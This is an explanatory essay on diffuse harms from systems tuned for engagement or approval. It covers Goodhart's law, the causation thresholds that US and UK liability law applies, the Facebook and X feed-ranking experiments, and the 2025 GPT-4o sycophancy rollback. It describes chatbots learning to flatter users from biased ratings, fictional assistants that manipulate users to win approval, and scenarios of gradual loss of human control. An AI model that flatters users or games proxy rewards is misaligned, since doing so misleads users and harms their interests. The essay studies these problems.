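# Diffuse harms from systems optimised for engagement and approval, and how liability law handles them

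## How harm can build up without anyone intending it

Diffuse harm is spread thinly across many people over a long time, has several causes, and shows up mainly in statistics. Air pollution is a familiar example, and researchers, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers now describe some effects of social media feeds, recommender systems and chatbots in the same terms. Companies tune these products to increase measures of user behaviour, such as clicks, comments, time spent and thumbs-up ratings. This tuning can leave a population worse off even though nobody at the company wanted that and no single evening with the product did anyone much damage. Liability law has trouble with such harm because a claim for damages normally links one injured person to one defendant, and a difference between two percentages does not identify the people who were harmed.

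### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company tunes a system to raise in place of what its makers or users want. Social networks use engagement (recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares, return visits and time spent) because they already log it and have no record of whether an hour on the network did somebody good. Engagement is a fair guide at first, because people tend to return to things they like. Developers who train a chatbot on its users' ratings rely on the same kind of proxy.

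A metric becomes a less reliable guide the harder people optimise for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He originally wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people put pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Manheim and Garrabrant treat the failure as a matter of degree, in which people optimise for a metric that can improve a system until further optimisation does nothing or does harm.

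Suppose a city pays its bus drivers a bonus for punctuality. Before the bonus, the punctual routes were mostly the well-run ones. Afterwards, some drivers find that the easiest way to keep to the timetable is to drive past stops where people are waiting, and the punctuality figures rise to their highest level yet.

The same thing can happen in software without anyone cutting corners. A company typically improves a feed by A/B testing, in which it randomly assigns users to one of two versions and keeps the version that gets more engagement. It therefore keeps any change that raises engagement, whether users end up better or worse off. This hardly matters early on, because plenty of changes raise engagement by making the product better, such as by loading pages faster or removing spam. As those changes run out, more and more of the remaining ones raise engagement in other ways, such as by cutting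 into users' sleep, which the test doesn't measure.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, lists what engagement leaves out: the user's long-term cognitive health, the vulnerability of adolescents, the quality of public discourse, and the welfare of people who do not use the platform. If outrage holds attention, tuning a system for attention produces outrage. On Chang's account, the optimiser is competent, but its objective covers too short a period and too few people. Chang offers this as an illustration and presents no measurements, but if the diagnosis is right, a more capable optimiser with the same objective will not help.

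### Four features of diffuse harm

*Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026), an essay for engineers, compares engagement-driven platforms to leaded petrol and cigarettes. Leaded petrol lowered the IQs of a generation of children, though no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury. Diffuse harms like this are large in total, but each person's share is small, often too small for them to notice.

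Harm that grows slowly is harder still to notice. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) draws on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who compares harm from algorithms with environmental harm. Each release of waste from a refinery may have little effect, but the releases add up. The neighbours may not know what they are breathing. If one develops asthma, the cause could be the refinery, genes, or something else in the environment.

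This last difficulty, that a harm can have several causes, weakens claims in court the most. Some diseases have a defining cause. Broadbent (2015) points out in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that a patient with no *Vibrio cholerae* in the gut does not have cholera, however ill the patient is. Most cancers have no known defining cause, and neither do depression and anxiety, the illnesses most often cited in complaints about social media.

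Harm can be estimated statistically even when individual cases can't be traced to their cause. The *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden of Foodborne Disease* does this for aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce in food. Aflatoxin raises the risk of liver cancer, but nobody can tell whether it caused a particular case. The framework therefore compares the number of cancers at present exposure with the number expected at some minimal exposure, and attributes the difference to aflatoxin.

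### The idea in writing on AI

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described AI causing harm gradually, rather than a malicious machine seizing power overnight. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals that are harder to measure, such as helping Bob figure out whether he should. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises the measurable goal. Reported life satisfaction can then rise without people living better lives, and reported crime can fall without any drop in actual crime.

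Christiano grants that people will be able to correct bad measures for a while, as they have in the past, but he expects this to stop working once the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct. Even then, there may be no moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. He also concedes that in the short term the process will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. That leaves few early signs by which to test his theory, but the description fits the more modest cases of feeds and chatbots rather well.

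*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, sorts harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology with so many creators that no one is uniquely accountable for it. The paper gives the example of the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms from different firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

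Most of the taxonomy concerns technology with an identifiable maker, and Critch and Russell illustrate these cases with fictional stories. In one, a company releases an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each reply is a good idea. The assistant learns from positive feedback, which it receives whenever a user sends the suggested message. Users send more of the suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous, for instance by hinting that the other person might take offence, so the explanations become more alarming. Over some years, a large part of the population grows secretive and easy to offend. The company didn't intend this, and wishes it had asked people how they felt about their email. Critch and Russell classify this harm as "worse than expected".

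In another of their stories, a chatbot that advises people about stress passes a six-month trial with almost no regrets among its users. Then more than half of all people in their twenties start using it. Whole groups of friends receive the same advice to get some distance from their stressors, and they leave their jobs and colleges together. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, so it could not have revealed this effect. A third company learns from its A/B tests that it gains users when its users create problems for one another. With "willful indifference", it continues the strategy because it is profitable, despite complaints from its own staff. The stories show that companies using the same tuning process can be to blame to quite different degrees, though they prove nothing about any actual product.

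Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no machine seeks power. One of their six core claims applies directly to feeds. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. They fear that humans could permanently lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The claim about rewards does not depend on that assumption, because it can hold for a recommender system that already exists.

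### What a damages claim must prove

A person who sues for damages in a common-law country such as the United States must normally prove four things. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The defendant breached the duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable person or company would have. The breach caused the harm. And the harm was an injury of a kind that the law compensates, which a diagnosed illness usually is and a slightly worse mood usually is not. (In the United States an online service may also escape before anyone reaches these questions, under Section 230, the statute that protects it from being treated as the publisher of what its users post.)

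Plaintiffs usually do not have to prove that a company intended harm. Most of these claims rest on negligence, and a company can be careless even with the best intentions. Claims over defective products often do not require proof of carelessness either, though it is disputed whether a feed or a chatbot is a product. Intent and knowledge matter elsewhere. Fraud requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff, usually require malice or a conscious disregard of danger. The company that ignored its own staff would face a much greater risk on these grounds than the maker of the anxious email assistant, which would face little. This is one reason plaintiffs' lawyers look so hard for internal research and emails.

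So causation, not the absence of intent, is the harder obstacle for claims over diffuse harm. Courts divide it into general causation, which is whether a product can cause a kind of injury at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. The usual test for specific causation is whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the exposure. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) explains that the but-for test concerns what would have happened to one person without the exposure, while a general causal claim concerns probabilities in a population.

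Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, provides evidence about general causation. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) give the classic example in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges. In the 1950s Doll and Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. An association like this may still be misleading. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to something they suspect is toxic, so they mostly observe people who have exposed themselves to it, and those people may differ from others in other respects. A court has to consider whether bias, chance or some third factor could explain the association before it accepts that the exposure is a cause.

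Even a perfect study cannot establish what caused a single plaintiff's harm, a question that Green and colleagues place "beyond the limits of epidemiology". Courts must still answer that question, and they have done so using probability.

### One million teenagers

Suppose one million teenagers use a product and 12% of them fall ill over some period, compared with 10% of otherwise similar teenagers who do not use it. If the studies are excellent and everyone accepts that the product explains the difference, general causation is settled.

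The relative risk (RR) is the rate of illness among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, here 12/10 = 1.2. Of the million users, 120,000 fall ill. Without the product, 100,000 would have fallen ill, so there are 20,000 extra cases.

Now one of the 120,000 sues. The probability of causation (PC) is the chance that her illness would not have happened without the exposure. If nothing distinguishes her from the others, it is the share of extra cases among all the cases:

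PC = 20,000 / 120,000 = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

In civil cases, a plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. If a product caused 20,000 of 120,000 illnesses, the probability that it caused any one plaintiff's illness is about 17%, so she loses. All 120,000 people could sue, and on this evidence all of them would lose, including the 20,000 the product made ill. A company that had forecast those 20,000 illnesses might well be careless to go ahead, so the plaintiffs could win on breach. They would still lose on causation, because the forecast doesn't show that the product probably caused any particular plaintiff's illness.

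The formula can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. This exceeds 1/2 only when RR is greater than 2, meaning the exposure more than doubles the risk. The outcomes below assume a fixed background rate of 10%.

| Rate among users | Users who fall ill | Extra cases | Relative risk | Probability of causation | Plaintiffs who can win on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
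| 12% | 120,000 | 20,000 | 1.2 | 17% | none |
| 15% | 150,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 | 33% | none |
| 20% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 50% | none |
| 21% | 210,000 | 110,000 | 2.1 | 52% | all 210,000 |

Between the last two rows, the harm grows by a tenth, but the company's exposure goes from nothing to 210,000 awards, 100,000 of them for illnesses that would have occurred anyway. Green and colleagues report that commentators have criticised this all-or-nothing pattern because it overcharges defendants just above the threshold and lets off those below it. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the second problem is the worrying one, because a small relative risk spread over so many people can cause a great many illnesses without the company being liable for any of them.

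American courts were using this arithmetic by 1982, when *Cook v. United States* was decided. The case, listed in the Tortini blog's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, concerned people who had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that wherever vaccination more than doubled the risk, a given case was more likely than not due to the vaccine. Broadbent applies the same reasoning to tobacco, supposing that smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers. About one in every 20 smokers with the disease would then have developed it anyway, so the formula gives a 95% probability that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer. He uses the example to criticise South Korea's Supreme Court, which had held that a correlation of this kind did not establish the cause of an individual smoker's cancer. In his view,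 the court had confused proof that causation is probable with proof that it is certain.

### Why 17% may be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the 1980s that the formula can understate the true probability. It counts only people who fell ill but would otherwise have stayed well throughout the study. An exposure can also make people ill sooner when they would have fallen ill anyway. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts treat an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all.

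Morfeld's *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (2004) illustrates the gap with a four-person example. A and B are exposed to something, and each has an identical twin who is not. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later in the study. B and B's twin survive. Half of the exposed people and half of the unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero. Yet the exposure shortened A's life, and A's was the only death among the exposed.

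The same reasoning applies to the teenagers. Suppose that, of the 100,000 who would have fallen ill without the product, 50,000 fell ill a year earlier because of it. The rates at the end of the study are still 12% and 10%, and the relative risk is still 1.2. But the product has now contributed to 70,000 of the 120,000 illnesses, or 58%, which puts every plaintiff above the 50% threshold. If it hastened all 100,000, the figure would be 100%. The two rates alone are consistent with any figure from 17% upwards, so Broadbent treats the formula as a lower bound. A relative risk above 2 can establish that causation is likely, but one below 2 doesn't show that it is unlikely.

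The objection seems mathematically unanswerable, but that doesn't mean it helps a plaintiff. Tortini, which takes the defence side, concedes that such objections are "potentially true" but replies that the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff. It adds that if there is serious evidence that an exposure works differently in some group, researchers can study that group. A teenager who can say only that her probability lies between 17% and 100% has not shown that it exceeds 50%.

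Courts have not settled on a fixed threshold for causation. Green and colleagues cite a 2002 decision in which a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat a doubled risk as a "password" to causation and instead weighed it with the rest of the evidence. In Britain, the Supreme Court discussed a "doubles the risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, but the judges disagreed about it and it did not decide the appeal. Laleng and Feeny find in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2021) that lawyers and judges still refer to the test.

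Evidence about the plaintiff herself can still help her case. If an expert can rule out other causes of her illness, the probability that the product was responsible goes up. In an example from Green and colleagues, ruling out a genetic cause lowers the relative risk that a plaintiff needs from 2 to 1.5. Our teenager would have to rule out more. The product adds two percentage points of risk to a background of ten, so she must rule out causes that account for more than eight of the ten (assuming that the product adds the same two points among teenagers who lack those causes). Green and colleagues warn that the method is valid only where a substantial proportion of the competing causes are known, and that it is of little benefit for most birth defects, whose causes are largely unknown. The difficulty with teenage depression is that the known contributors are so common. An expert would have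 to exclude family history, trouble at school, poor sleep and many other causes in one particular person, some years later.

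## Facebook's and X's feeds: ranking by engagement and political hostility

In January 2018 Facebook began changing its feed to favour posts that get people interacting with one another. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this would strengthen bonds between friends and family. By April 2019 the company's researchers were reporting complaints from European political parties that the new ranking pushed them towards attacking their opponents. Most of what the public knows about this comes from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021. Academics have also run experiments on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) to test whether such feeds make people more hostile to their political opponents, with differing results.

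### How a feed ranks posts

Far more posts are available than anyone will read, so software narrows them to a few hundred candidates, scores each one and puts the highest scores first. On most platforms the score is mainly a weighted sum of predictions, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022):

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + the same for each other reaction

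Staff choose the weight given to each type of engagement. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each user is to engage with each post in each of these ways. It bases these estimates on how similar users reacted to similar posts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Facebook also adjusted the total score for how close the user was to whoever had posted.

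Suppose two posts could appear in a user's feed, a friend's holiday photo and an attack on a politician. The table gives their scores, first with the weights Facebook reportedly used in 2018 (1 for a like, 30 for a substantial comment) and then with a lower weight on comments.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 30 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
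| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Attack on a politician | 5% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo as the attack, but the feed ranks the attack first whenever a comment counts for more than 7.5 likes. An angry comment adds as much to a post's score as a kind one. Someone could have chosen the weight of 30 for comments without having any view about politics.

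*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's code, points out that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of reactions. People often misread them as exchange rates between reactions that have already happened. For example, X's published weights include 0.5 for a like and −234 for reporting a post, and a rumour spread that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. Comments are also rarer than likes, so part of Facebook's weight of 30 made up for that.

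Companies rank feeds by engagement because it keeps people coming back. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay with a platform longer, and spend more time on it, than users with chronological feeds.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the internal documents, identified a second motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

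The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The broadcaster KEYT reported that the company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. This finding supports the multipliers better than it supports the thirtyfold gap between a like and a significant comment.

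The change worked as a business measure. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists came to much the same view. In one memo they wrote of "unhealthy side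 effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and they found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

The political evidence comes mainly from Facebook's internal report of April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

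Parties have a reason to blame someone else for their own nastiness, and outside data only partly support them. A Washington Post investigation, republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), included an analysis of Polish parties' posts by the analytics firm Sotrender. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the main page of the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere. So there is decent evidence that attacks were shared more widely after the change, but weaker evidence that the change led parties to attack more.

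### Fixes and refusals

Facebook's staff proposed a series of repairs, and the company accepted several of them.

| When | Proposal | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, drop the boost for posts likely to spread down long chains of reshares | Adopted, after tests showed less false content | Hagey and Horwitz |
| April 2020 | Extend that change to other kinds of post | Zuckerberg was open to a test, but not to a launch with a material cost to MSI | Hagey and Horwitz |
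| 2020 | Cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 | Adopted, but the weight of a comment stayed high | Narayanan |
| By October 2020 | Cut the weight of an angry emoji from five to zero | Adopted in stages | Stars and Stripes |
| Early 2021 | Demote posts that users would call "bad for the world" | Adopted in a weaker form, because the first version made people open the app less often | Narayanan |
| August 2021 | Put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Facebook expanded its tests | Hagey and Horwitz |

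Narayanan suspects the cut to reshares may have backfired, because it left comments as by far the most valuable reaction, and posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. He adds that nobody outside the company can check this without more documents.

Facebook, now Meta, rejected the wider accusation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The spokesperson added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for people than the alternative. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think the company pushed anger for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads next to angry posts. These are fair replies to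 the charge that Facebook caused or wanted polarisation. But the company's general denials do not address the narrower charge in the memos, that the ranking gave publishers and politicians a reason to be nastier.

It is hard to attribute the damage to a single decision. Managers picked a metric meant to get friends talking, and data scientists gave comments a heavy weight. The model then learned which posts drew comments. Thousands of people argued with posts that annoyed them, which led it to predict more arguments. Party staff watched their engagement figures and copied what worked, and each party that did so put more restrained rivals at a greater disadvantage. James Barnes, a former employee, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

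That defence is good for 2018 but gets weaker afterwards. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had seen test results for a specific fix, and he made its wider launch depend on how much it lowered the same metric that had caused the trouble. Such knowledge can matter a great deal in court, but nobody can claim damages for political hostility. Plaintiffs who sued platforms over extremist violence did have injuries they could claim for, but most of them lost for other reasons. Pressure on Facebook for answers came mainly from legislators. Haugen gave evidence to British lawmakers in October 2021, and members of the European Parliament proposed forcing platforms to be more open about their algorithms.

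### Experiments during the 2020 US election

Unlike internal memos, experiments can show how much a feed changes its users' feelings, because they compare similar people who have different feeds. These experiments usually measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Researchers commonly ask people to rate how warm they feel towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

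*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed (newest posts first), while the others kept the usual algorithm. The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the group's exposure to uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarisation or any other key attitude.

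In a blog post on the Meta experiments, Cunningham (2023) calculated how large an effect the study could have missed. The 95% confidence interval for affective polarisation was about ±0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or roughly 25 degrees on the thermometer, so 0.03 standard deviations is about two-thirds of a degree.

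Two sister studies ran over the same months. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. The other reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither found a measurable effect on polarisation.

A dispute followed over what the ordinary feed was in those months. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, some of them to limit voter-fraud misinformation. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the comparison group's feed. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess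 and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures may explain much of that gap. It is hard to say exactly how much, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal *Science* that the company had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reported. The criticism most weakens the idea that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarisation less, though a calmer comparison feed would also have left less hostility for the experiment to detect.

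### Experiments on X

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied which tweets engagement ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which ones the algorithm had chosen.

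The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more animosity towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading these tweets, readers also felt worse about those opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But the new order mostly removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before, so ranking by what people ask for may make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer.

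Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to re-order X feeds as they loaded, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed it. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated posts with at least four of them as hostile. For one week, it moved hostile posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

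People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in American polarisation. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. The evidence is stronger because feelings shifted in opposite directions in the two experiments and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study didn't measure how long the change lasted.

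Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, which complicates the idea that platforms profit from hostility. But the sample was small for detecting differences in engagement. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, against 0.52% in their control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. A company that tests changes on millions of users would detect much smaller differences.

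In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Unlike the Facebook experiment, this one included people who had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

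Turning the algorithm on moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning it off had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts stay in a user's feed after the algorithm is turned off. The explanation is plausible, but only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose it may differ from other users in ways a survey does not measure.

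A shift towards conservative opinions is different from political hostility, and people will disagree about whether it is a harm. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in either direction on affective polarisation.

### Why the findings differ

Differences in what each team changed explain much of the disagreement. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it showed users less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and these effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts.

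The platforms also differ in how much political content there is to remove. It made up about 14% of what Facebook users saw in 2020. The share was 32% among Piccardi's participants on X, partly because the team had screened out people who saw hardly any. Imprecision probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since an effect of two degrees would be around 0.09 standard deviations on Cunningham's scale, three times the margin of error in the Facebook experiment.

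Timing also matters, because Milli's users gave their reactions straight after reading each tweet, when any effect should be strongest, whereas Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks into a presidential campaign. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Facebook experiment found no effect because it only turned an algorithm off, after it had already shaped whom people followed for years. That could explain the result for political opinions but not for hostility, which did not change on X even when Gauthier and colleagues turned the algorithm on.

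### What randomising individuals misses

All these experiments compare individuals who live in the same political environment. Such comparisons can miss most of a feed's effects when spillovers, meaning effects on people who did not receive the treatment, are large.

Experiments that compare chronological and algorithmic feeds can understate the effect of engagement ranking, because ranking can also change what parties post. If a follower of the Polish party that went from 50% negative posts to 80% has a chronological feed, 80% of the party's posts in it will be negative. If another follower has an algorithmic feed that favours the attacks, the share might be 85%. An experiment comparing the two would put the algorithm's effect at five percentage points. But if no one had engagement ranking, the party would have had no reason to change, and both followers would see 50%. The full effect is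 therefore 35 points, seven times the experiment's estimate.

The same thing happens among friends. People in the chronological group still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and passed on. Publishers adapt too, and an experiment of three months cannot undo habits that newsrooms and party offices have built up over years. Narayanan argues that a longer A/B test would not solve this problem, because damage to democracy reaches the test group and the control group alike. (Studies of teenagers' mental health face a version of it, since a teenager who leaves an app still has friends on it.)

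Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments would measure, once one allows for longer exposure, the influence of friends and family, and how little the experiments changed what each person saw. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and a half of the rise in polarisation over 40 years. This rough estimate shows only that the experiments cannot rule out a large effect. Spillovers can also make the total effect smaller than an experiment measures. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, politicians might learn to word their attacks so that the classifier missed them, and the benefit that Piccardi and colleagues measured would shrink.

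Comparing whole countries avoids the spillover problem but again makes it hard to tell one cause from another. Existing comparisons mostly favour Facebook. Cunningham notes that American polarisation was rising for about 20 years before social media, that between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and that other countries show no consistent rise. He concludes that social media probably did not cause most of the increase. A Facebook spokesperson argued similarly in 2021 that if the platform were the chief cause, polarisation would be rising wherever it is popular. This is a good argument against Facebook being the chief cause but a poor one against it being a contributing cause, because Facebook could add to hostility everywhere while other forces reduce it overall in some countries.

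## Chatbots trained on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a chatbot on its users' approval changes the content itself, because a chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a feed only selects among posts that people have already written. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company published two accounts of the mistake. Researchers have measured the short-term effects of such flattery on people, but have so far only inferred its effect on a society over years.

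### From ratings to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, which does not by itself make the model helpful. Developers have traditionally added three more steps. They show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

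P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. The reward model is used because human raters could not read that many replies.

A reward model can learn to favour flattery even if nobody asks for it. Suppose a user states something false, and raters compare a reply that agrees with one that politely corrects it. Some raters share the mistake, others don't check, and a few like the friendlier answer, so 60% choose the reply that agrees. The reward model learns to score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

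How far this moves the chatbot depends on how hard the developers train it. They usually subtract a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If the chatbot used to give the two replies equally often, full training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| Penalty β | Odds of agreeing | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
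| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1 the chatbot agrees with users as often as raters preferred agreement. At β = 0.1 it agrees nearly always, and the 40% of raters who preferred the correction have almost no influence. Even a small bias in the ratings is therefore enough for Goodhart's law to apply.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the early evidence that real ratings contain such a bias. The researchers labelled pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so training on this data would push a chatbot towards both truthfulness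 and agreement with the user.

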